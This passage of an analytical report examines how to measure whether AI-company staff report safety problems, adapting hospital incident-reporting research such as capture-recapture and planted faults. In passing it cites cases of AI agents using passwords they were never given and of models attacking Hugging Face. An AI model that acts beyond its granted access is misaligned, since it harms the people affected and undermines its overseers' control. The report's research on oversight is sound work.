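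| Open discussion that settles concerns | Falls, because fewer concerns need a formal report | Staff are afraid to speak up |
| Duplicate reports | Rises | There are many separate problems |
| Campaigns | Jumps, if the company counts every submission | The company has suddenly become more dangerous |
| Reporting targets | Rises, mostly through trivial or divided reports | Safety culture has improved |

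## How can one tell more reporting from more problems?

A company can't tell from its report count alone why the count changed. Hospital managers have the same problem. For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), inspectors from the US health department's watchdog interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals. Ten said their incident data were sometimes hard to interpret. More reports of one kind of event could mean that it was happening more often or that staff were reporting it more.

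One can tell them apart by finding problems without relying on staff reports, then checking what share of those problems staff had also reported. Labs B and D, the imaginary companies, have 105 reports each. Suppose independent reviewers search each lab's records until they find 40 problems. Staff report 42% of problems at Lab B and 10% at Lab D, so about 17 of the 40 should already be in Lab B's reporting system, compared with only about 4 in Lab D's.

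The same check works for one company over time. Suppose reports rose from 60 to 90 in a year. If the share of problems reported rose from 30% to 45%, the number of problems probably stayed at about 200, because 60/0.30 and 90/0.45 both equal 200. If the share stayed at 30%, the number of problems probably rose from about 200 to 300.

### What patient records reveal

The hospital inspectors started with 780 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers searched their records for signs of trouble, and physicians then identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events, and got answers about 293. Staff had reported 40 of them, or 14%. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the inspectors asked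 two years later and hospitals may have lost or withheld some reports.

Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. This fits the idea that culture has little effect on whether staff report events that everyone sees. But serious events weren't necessarily visible. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 that led to permanent disability or death.

According to administrators, staff probably hadn't regarded 62% of all the events as reportable, for example because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. None of the 34 hospitals had a list of events that staff must report. A nurse who sees an infection and considers it normal has noticed the event but hasn't recognized it as a problem, so her silence doesn't clearly belong under either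 d or r. A clear list might get her to report it even if she trusted her managers no more than before.

HHS OIG published a similar review in 2025, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, about patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 (35%) of 266 harmful events and missed 49%, and that the inspectors couldn't tell what had happened with the other 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm.

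The newer figure of 35% includes events that hospitals found by means other than staff reports, most often by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, so comparing it with the 14% from ten years earlier doesn't show that reporting rose. Hospitals may have become better at searching for events while their staff reported no more than before. An AI company would create the same confusion if it added automated alerts to its count of staff reports.

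Even in hospitals that work hard on safety, staff can report only a very small share of harmful events. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, studied three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched patients' charts for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal blood test. They looked more closely at each trigger, and a physician confirmed whether medical care had harmed the patient. This method found 354 harmful events in 795 patients' records. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and staff had voluntarily reported 4.

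All of the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the trigger method, and the institute partly funded the study. The three figures also add up to 393, the total the researchers give for all methods combined, which would be right only if no two methods found the same event. So the figures can't show how many of the 354 events staff had also reported. But a fuller review at one of the hospitals supports the same conclusion, because voluntary reporting there had identified none of the patients who suffered harm.

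An AI company could define its own triggers, such as an agent trying to use a password it was never given or a safety test finishing suspiciously fast. When one occurred, a reviewer would read the surrounding logs and compare what they found with what staff had reported.

### Separating noticing from reporting

Record reviews usually measure d × r, the share of problems that staff both notice and report. At two large teaching hospitals in Sydney, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reviewed 3,291 patients' records for prescribing errors and also looked for signs that staff had noticed them (Macquarie University, *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*). They found 539 errors that could plausibly have harmed a patient. Staff had noticed 118 of these (22%) but reported only 7 of the 118 (6%).

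At those hospitals, teaching staff to notice twice as many errors would have added about 7 reports, while persuading them to report half of the errors they already noticed would have added 52. The exact shares are uncertain. If staff noticed some errors without writing them down, d was higher than 22% and r was lower than 6%.

The hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors, as one would expect if reporting varied more than safety did. But with only two hospitals, the result could easily have gone the other way by chance.

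Staff may file many reports even when they report a low share of harmful events. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) found that staff at 14 Dutch hospitals had reported only 10 of the 498 harmful events in the records, or 2%. Yet staff had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, only 12 of which described an event that the record reviewers had found. Staff often reported departures from procedure, which may not injure anyone.

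Similarly, reviewers at an AI company might search logs for agents misusing passwords while staff mostly report badly designed tests. The two lists would then hardly overlap, even if staff reported a great deal. The reported share therefore applies only to the kinds of problem that the second route can find.

### Estimating the problems that nobody found

With two lists, one can also estimate how many problems are on neither. Statisticians call this capture–recapture, after the way ecologists count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

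Suppose staff at an AI company report 60 problems in a year. Independent reviewers, who haven't seen the staff reports, find 50 problems in the logs. Fifteen problems are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 15/50, or 30%, of the problems that the reviewers found. If staff also reported 30% of all the company's problems, their 60 reports are 30% of the total:

N = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different problems (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 would be on neither.

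This estimate is rough even if nothing goes wrong. A result of 15 out of 50 is compatible with a true share from about 19% to 44%, which would put the total between roughly 140 and 310. The estimate also depends on the reviewers correctly judging which entries describe the same problem. It would be 300 if they were too strict and matched only 10 entries, or 150 if they were too generous and matched 20.

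The larger difficulty is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a problem on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. This is often false, because some problems are obvious to everyone. The invented company below has exactly the same two lists, but many more problems:

| Kind of problem | Problems that exist | Staff report | Log review finds | On both lists |
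|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Subtle | 280 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 310 | 60 | 50 | 15 |

Within each kind of problem, whether staff report a problem doesn't depend on whether reviewers find it. For example, staff report two thirds of the obvious problems and reviewers find half of them, so a third are on both lists. But staff and reviewers are both much better at finding obvious problems, and this increases the overall overlap. As a result, the formula gives 200 problems when there are really 310, and puts the share that staff report at 30% when it is 19%.

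Researchers who track diseases face the same problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases to the authorities, which could make the estimated total too low and reporting look more complete than it is. Milder cases of whooping cough are also less likely to reach the official figures, so *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a formula designed to give a lower bound. An AI company that suspects both its lists favour obvious problems could likewise treat 200 as a minimum.

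The estimate can also be too high. If engineers don't report problems that they expect the log reviewers to catch, the lists will overlap too little. With only 5 problems on both lists, the estimate would be 600. With none, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. This can happen in practice, since *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* compared five ways of finding harmful events and found no overlap between them.

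A third list helps, because researchers can then check whether problems on one list are unusually likely to be on another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, but found only one study that had used three. For its third list, an AI company might use problems that outside testers or customers found. Official incident notifications would be a weaker choice if companies follow notification rules as loosely as hospitals do. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had notified the authorities of only 5 of the 15 captured events they were required to report.

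These errors matter less for comparing companies than for counting problems. If obvious cases inflate the reported share by a similar amount at two companies, the one with the higher share probably still has better reporting. But this comparison requires reviewers to search equally hard at both companies. Otherwise, a company that hired better reviewers could make its staff look worse, because the reviewers would find more of the subtle problems that staff rarely report. In the table, staff would seem to report 67% of problems if the reviewers had found only the obvious ones (10 of 15), and 14% if they had found only the subtle ones (5 of 35).

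Log reviews also can't find objections that nobody voiced. An engineer's private belief that a launch is reckless leaves no trace in the logs, unlike an agent's misuse of a password. A confidential survey is probably the only practical way to measure such objections independently of reports.

### Planted problems

A company can plant a known number of problems and count how many of them staff report. For example, it could slip 20 harmless faults into its work, such as a test result with an impossible date or a fake password in an agent's logs. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how many mistakes auditors notice.

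If staff report 12 of the 20, the company's estimated d × r for faults of that kind is 60%, though the true figure could be between about 39% and 78%. Asking staff afterwards whether they had seen the other 8, and checking who had opened the files, would help to show whether those faults went unnoticed or were noticed but not reported.

The results are reliable only to the extent that planted faults resemble real ones. A manager who wants a good score can plant faults that nobody could miss. People may also search harder if they know a test is under way. If staff often find that strange results were planted, they may mistake a real problem for another drill.

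Some problems are also unsuitable for planting. A company shouldn't leak a real model to see whether anyone notices, and managers who staged a reckless decision to see who objected would probably lose more trust than the exercise was worth. Planting works best for small technical faults, which staff are least afraid to report, so it may overestimate how much staff report in general.

### Asking staff

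Scenario questions describe an event and ask the employee what she would do. One might read, "You discover that a colleague ran a dangerous-capability test with the wrong settings. The model has already been released. Would you report it, and to whom?" Because the question tells her about the problem, her answer concerns r, not d. To measure d, researchers could give her a page of logs with a hidden problem and ask whether anything looks wrong.

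Staff risk nothing by saying they would report a colleague, so their answers will probably make r look too high. The differences between answers are more useful. If 90% of staff say they would report a leaked password and 40% say they would report a director who skipped a test, staff are probably less willing to report the director, even if both figures are exaggerated. Scenarios can also show whether staff know what counts as a problem. In the American hospitals, events were often missed because staff did not know this.

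A more direct approach is to ask people in an anonymous survey how many problems they saw in the last three months and how many they reported. If they saw 80 and reported 24, r appears to be 30%. But people forget, and those most afraid to report may not trust the survey either. In English hospitals, staff answers about whether they had reported an incident matched recorded reports only weakly. The survey also can't measure d, because people can't count problems they didn't notice.

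These surveys can mislead even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose ten people see the same fault and one of them reports it. The survey would then show a reporting share of 10%, although the company knows about the fault. This also makes large, open teams look worse than small ones, because more people see each problem. To correct for this, researchers would need to ask what each problem was, or whether someone else had already reported it, and either question would make the survey less anonymous.

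### The share of near-misses and the speed of reports

A company can calculate some measures from its existing records alone, such as the share of reports that describe near-misses. Staff can usually keep quiet about a near-miss, so a high share might mean that r is high for events they could have hidden.

But the share also depends on the number of visible failures. A company with reports of 40 near-misses and 10 visible failures has a near-miss share of 80%. If it prevents half of the failures, the share rises to 89%, although staff report no more near-misses than before. Redefining a near-miss could change the share just as much. The two counts are more informative when kept separate and each divided by the same measure of activity.

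The time between noticing a problem and reporting it may reveal hesitation. If engineers usually report faults in their own code within a day but wait three weeks to report a manager's, they may be afraid, or they may be trying to settle the matter privately first. The time between a problem starting and somebody noticing it is better evidence about d.

Both delays leave out problems that nobody ever reports. A company where most people are afraid to report might have a median delay of one day because only confident people report anything. If people became less afraid, they might report problems they had kept to themselves for a year, and the average delay would rise even though the culture had improved. Reporters also often supply the date they noticed a problem themselves, and someone who waited too long has a reason to give a later date.

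### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 might seem to be a ready-made second list. For each, one could ask whether staff, automated monitoring or an outsider discovered it, and how long that took.

An outsider's tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors who had used its models outside their assigned work. The tip alone doesn't show whether employees missed this, noticed it and kept quiet, or reported it without result. Anthropic's safety filters didn't run for eleven months, but that period includes the time it took to notice, report and fix the problem, so it doesn't measure how quickly staff speak up.

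If an AI company's models attack another company, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face, the victim may notice even if nobody at the AI company does. Outsiders are much less likely to discover a faulty internal test, because it has no victim.

It also matters whether one asks about the incident or the hazard behind it. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. If an employee had, staff noticed and reported the hazard, even if someone else later discovered the incidents.

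A handful of incidents is too few to estimate the share of problems that staff report. If staff report half of a company's problems, there is a 1 in 8 chance that three problems chosen at random all went unreported.

Public incidents aren't a random sample of problems, though. Suppose a company has 100 problems. Staff report 60, and outsiders discover 5 of the other 40. The company has to admit to those 5, but it publishes only 2 of the 60 that staff reported. Staff would then have reported 2 of the 7 public incidents, or 29%, although they reported 60% of all the problems. If the company had published 30 of the 60, the figure would be 86%. Staff at a secretive company would therefore look much worse at reporting than staff at an open one, even if both behaved the same way.

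## How would the prediction be tested across AI companies?

Testing the prediction requires data from several companies at once, and competitors in other industries have supplied such data before. In 2022, about 42,000 employees of 23 British financial organisations answered the same culture survey, which the Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) had run every year since 2016.

The FCA, which regulates British finance, has also collected counts of complaints, in a survey that asked more than 1,000 investment banks, brokers and insurers how they recorded allegations of misconduct such as bullying and discrimination. When the survey began, the FCA warned that people could interpret the results differently, since a high number of complaints could indicate a healthy culture and a low number an unhealthy one. The number of allegations rose between 2021 and 2023. Without a rule set beforehand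 for interpreting the counts, people can attribute that rise to either more willingness to report or more misconduct.

### A study that could fail

The culture survey should leave out questions about reporting, because including them would make the result partly circular. Researchers could instead ask whether managers delay launches when a safety test goes badly, or whether teams have time to repeat a doubtful test. The FSCB asked whether senior leaders meant what they said, and agreement rose from 62% in 2016 to 73% in 2022. But three of its survey's core questions were about speaking up, so researchers who copied the survey would have to leave those out of the culture score.

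Some existing measures of safety culture would be unsuitable because they overlap too much with reporting. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, a study for the American nuclear regulator, represented each plant's safety culture by its "safety conscious work environment", which covers how free staff are to raise concerns. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on governance, but whistleblowing policies and reporting culture count towards the grade.

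The companies would also need a shared definition of a report, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each ask staff to report different things. It might be any recorded message in which someone inside the company tells a person who can act on it that a system, practice or decision may cause harm. This would include messages about problems that staff fixed the same day.

Researchers should separately count employees' reports of their own errors, reports of hazards and near-misses, and objections. They should also record how many people reported each problem. Automated alerts should be excluded. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI monitor reviews all its standard internal coding-agent deployments and flags suspicious actions. Such a system could produce thousands of alerts without any employee raising a concern.

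Howell and colleagues suggested that English hospitals should tightly define a few specific incidents for national reporting. AI companies could agree on a short list of incidents, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it. This would make the counts easier to compare. But a fixed list misses new kinds of hazard, so the study would also need the broader count.

The survey and the counts should cover the same period and come from different sources. In *Exploring relationships between hospital patient safety culture and Consumer Reports safety scores*, Smith, Yount and Sorra (2017) similarly compared staff surveys with separately compiled safety scores from about the same time.

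Before anyone sees the counts, the researchers should deposit their predictions with an outsider. For companies with better culture scores, these might be:

- Staff file more hazard and near-miss reports, by at least 25% for each standard deviation of the culture score.
- Staff report a larger share of the problems that independent reviewers find.
- Events that nobody can hide are no more common.
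- Employees take fewer concerns to regulators for each one they raise internally.

The 25% threshold is invented, but without a threshold, a defender of the prediction could say that any disappointing result is compatible with a tiny positive effect. The first prediction would fail if the 95% interval for the effect lay entirely below 25%. The researchers should make no prediction about the number of objections, because a better culture could raise or lower it.

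### What to divide the reports by

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 staff, but Company F uses AI agents for much more of its work. An agent run is one task that someone gives an agent. All the figures are invented.

| | Company E | Company F |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | 15 | 30 |
| Projects | 50 | 80 |
| Model evaluations | 300 | 600 |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Reports per 100 staff | 1.5 | 3.0 |
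| Reports per 10 projects | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| Reports per 100 evaluations | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reports per million agent runs | 15 | 3 |

Company F has twice as many reports per employee as Company E but only a fifth as many per agent run. If problems rise in proportion to agent runs, Company F has ten times as many problems per employee, and its staff report a much smaller share of them. If agents rarely cause problems, Company F's staff may be more willing to report. These rates alone can't show which is true.

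Each denominator has a weakness. Headcount measures how many people could file a report but not how much dangerous work they supervise. Projects vary in size, and a company can split one evaluation into ten. An agent run might last five seconds or a week, so two companies could count the same work very differently.

The denominator should match the kind of report. Reports of tests with the wrong settings should be divided by the number of evaluations, and reports of misbehaving agents by agent runs or hours of agent work. For the overall comparison, the number of staff is probably the least bad choice, because it is hard to manipulate and the survey measures the culture of those same employees. The researchers should choose the denominator before seeing the data and publish the other rates too. If changing the denominator reverses the ranking, as it does here, they should call the result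 undecided.

### How many companies would be enough?

Assume that staff file 1.5 safety reports per 100 employees each year. This is close to the median for corporate hotlines on all subjects, so the true figure for AI safety could be much lower.

A company with 1,000 staff would then receive about 15 reports a year, though the count would vary by chance. If a company receives 15 in a year, the 95% interval for its underlying yearly average is about 8 to 25. This interval is based on the Poisson distribution, which assumes that reports are independent. They often aren't, since one alarming launch may prompt several. If every problem prompted three reports, the 15 would come from only 5 problems, and the interval would widen to about 5 to 35.

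Suppose a second company of the same size has a rate 50% higher, so that it can expect 22.5 reports. The expected difference, divided by its standard error, is:

z = (22.5 − 15) / √(22.5 + 15) ≈ 1.2

A difference is conventionally significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96. A one-year comparison would have only about a 23% chance of detecting the difference here. With four times the staff, the expected counts are 60 and 90, z is about 2.4, and the chance is about 69%. Four years of counts from the smaller companies would give the same chance if nothing else changed in that time.

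But more reports only make it clearer that these two companies differ. The reports don't show that culture is the reason, because the companies also differ in size, products, management and much else. Researchers need to compare many companies to connect reports with culture.

With seven companies, a correlation between culture scores and reporting rates has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. Fewer than seven may take part, because only five of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* answered its survey. With five, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88. The companies that volunteer may also have better cultures than those that don't, which would leave less variation to study.

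In the English hospital data, the largest correlation between a staff survey answer and the reporting rate was 0.26. If the true correlation among AI companies were the same, researchers would need about 114 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With seven companies, the chance would be about 8%, barely above the 5% chance of finding a correlation if culture had no effect.

A null result would be almost as uninformative. If the observed correlation among seven companies were zero, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.75 to +0.75.

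Random variation in the counts makes an effect even harder to detect. Suppose the companies' underlying averages vary around 15 reports a year with a standard deviation of 5. Even if culture determined those averages perfectly, the expected correlation between culture and a single year's counts would be only about 0.79. A comparison of whole companies could therefore detect a very large effect but would almost certainly miss a modest one.

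### Comparing teams

Seven companies with 20 teams each would provide 140 teams, enough in principle to detect a correlation of 0.26. Comparing teams only within the same company also removes differences in law, pay, contracts and company-wide reporting rules.

Culture may also vary more between teams than between organisations. *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings*, a survey of hospital staff, found significant differences between clinical units on almost every aspect of culture, but none between hospitals. Intensive care units scored lowest.

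The main obstacle is the small number of reports. If 1,000 staff work in 20 teams of 50, each team would file an average of 0.75 reports a year, and nearly half would file none. If teams' underlying rates varied by the same proportion as the companies' did above, and culture predicted those rates perfectly, the correlation between culture and report counts would still be about 0.28. Researchers would need several years of data or a log that captures far more small events.

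Teams also do different work. In the English data, reports from pharmacies had about three times the odds of describing a harmless incident. Howell and colleagues suggested that this was because pharmacists check medicines closely, though they acknowledged that pharmacies might have more near-misses. Likewise, a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities would probably report more than a team that designs the website. A fairer test would compare evaluation teams with each other, or the same team before and after it gets a new manager.

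Even if teams with healthier safety cultures report more than other teams in the same company, companies with healthier cultures may not report more than other companies. Suppose Company G has three teams of equal size, which score 4, 5 and 6 on a culture survey and file 8, 10 and 12 near-miss reports. Company H has three teams of the same size, which score 6, 7 and 8 and file 3, 5 and 7 reports. Within each company, a team that scores one point higher files two more reports. But Company H files half as many reports as Company G, even though its average score is two points higher.

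This could happen if Company H had better access controls, which prevented most password misuse in every team. N would be low throughout the company, but willingness to report would still depend on each team's manager. More reports in better teams would therefore support the idea that culture affects reporting, but wouldn't justify ranking companies by their report counts.

### Following one company over time

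Following one company over time avoids comparing companies with different products, workforces and definitions of a report. It also shows whether a change in culture comes before a change in reports. But a company that had 15 reports last year would need about 28 this year for the rise to be clearly more than chance.

Other changes can produce a rise that large. In January 2026, California's SB 53 took effect and OpenAI (2026) announced that it had revised its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it gave its staff an updated policy the next month, with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might breach its safety framework. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. If either company had more reports in 2026 than in 2025, it would be hard to say how much of the increase came from a better culture.

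A company could learn more by introducing a change to some teams before others. Suppose it wants to train managers to respond better to bad news. It could train the managers of a randomly chosen half of its teams in spring and the rest in autumn. A frightening incident in June would affect both halves, so a difference between them over the summer would be due to the training or to chance.

This experiment would provide the best evidence on whether changing managers' behavior changes how much staff report, although it would test only the changes the training produced. At the assumed reporting rate, each half of a 1,000-person company would file only about four reports in six months, so the experiment would need to use the much larger counts of minor hazards and near-misses.

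### What each result would mean

The table describes what researchers might find at companies with better culture scores.

| Measure | Supports the prediction | Counts against it | Leaves it undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Clearly higher rate | Lower rate, or an increase clearly smaller than the threshold | The interval includes both no effect and a large one, or the ranking depends on the denominator |
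| Reporting share | Staff report more of the problems that reviewers find | Staff report the same share or less | Reviewers searched harder at some companies |
| Events that nobody can hide | No more common | No result on its own | More common, which suggests riskier work |
| Anonymous share | Lower, with more named reports | Higher, with fewer named reports | It changes when a company introduces a web form |
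| External disclosures per internal report | Lower | Higher | Contracts or leak investigations discourage people from going outside |

The result should depend on the near-miss rate, because the prediction is about the number of reports. The other measures help to explain the result. Suppose the companies with healthier safety cultures had fewer near-miss reports, fewer events that nobody could hide and a higher reporting share. Their staff would be more willing to report problems, but prevention would have reduced the number of problems enough that total reports still fell. The prediction would be wrong for those companies, even though the theory behind it was partly right, unless the researchers had named them in advance as exceptions like Lab C.

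If companies with healthier safety cultures had more near-miss reports but the same reporting share, they might just have more problems. The reporting share is useful here because researchers can measure it more precisely by searching more logs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a share of 30% at one company from 45% at another, they would need about 160 independently found problems at each. Searching more logs would not make up for the small number of companies available to compare, though.

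The share of reports made anonymously is the weakest measure in the table. AIWI recommends tracking it as an indication of trust, but it can rise when reporting improves. Suppose a company had 10 reports last year, all signed. This year it has 12 signed reports and 12 anonymous ones, because frightened employees who used to stay silent have started using the hotline. The anonymous share has risen from zero to 50%, and the company knows about more of its problems.

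The test would need a count of external disclosures from the authorities that receive them, like the NRC's count of allegations at nuclear plants, because press reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

The same concern may also appear in both the internal and the external count. AIWI says that in 75% of successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, the whistleblower had reported internally first. A company where every external disclosure began as an ignored internal report has a different problem from one where staff went straight to the regulator, even if the ratio is the same. Where possible, the authorities should record whether the person had first reported the concern to the company.

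### What companies would have to release

For each report, the researchers would need the month, the kind of concern, the channel, whether the reporter gave their name, and whether someone had already reported the same problem. They would also need the number of staff in each team, how much work the company did, a list of events that nobody could hide, and the dates of any changes to reporting rules. Companies would have to record these details when they receive a report. In the English hospital database, only 16% of reports included the reporter's job, which makes it hard to compare professions afterwards.

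Some of this information probably exists already. Anthropic's anonymous channel uses software from NAVEX, and AIWI notes that the company has promised to monitor how well its reporting policy works, with internal and external reviews. A company that keeps such records could count its reports with little extra work, although the count would miss concerns raised informally.

An independent body could hold the detailed data and publish only the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial precedent. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside companies might operate outside human control, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models internally. An independent body could also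 use such information to count agent runs. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. A body that handled report counts could make the same kind of statement, so that readers would know whether a company had removed anything important.

Internal reports are more sensitive than usage figures because they could expose the people who made them, even with names removed. If a company publishes a total of 15 reports, and 14 for all its teams except security, readers can work out that one came from security. If that team has six people, colleagues may guess who filed it.

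To reduce this danger, the independent body could replace team names with codes, combine small teams, and publish nothing about groups with fewer than, say, 50 people or 5 reports. It could also wait a year before publishing and check whether anyone could work out a hidden figure by subtracting one published total from another. The reports themselves should stay inside the company, where outside reviewers could read a sample to check that staff had classified them properly.

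The culture survey needs similar protection. To compare teams, researchers have to know which team each answer came from, but they don't need to know who gave it or link it to that person's reports. Managers should see only averages for large groups, so frightened employees have less reason to give flattering answers.

Such data can eventually reach other researchers, as the datasets from the FSCB's annual surveys did through the UK Data Service's archive. The FSCB also avoided measuring or ranking culture directly, because it held that different cultures can produce equally good outcomes. AI companies might be more willing to take part on similar terms. Researchers could still test whether culture scores and reporting rates are correlated without publishing a ranking of companies. A published ranking would give every company a reason to improve its numbers instead of its culture.
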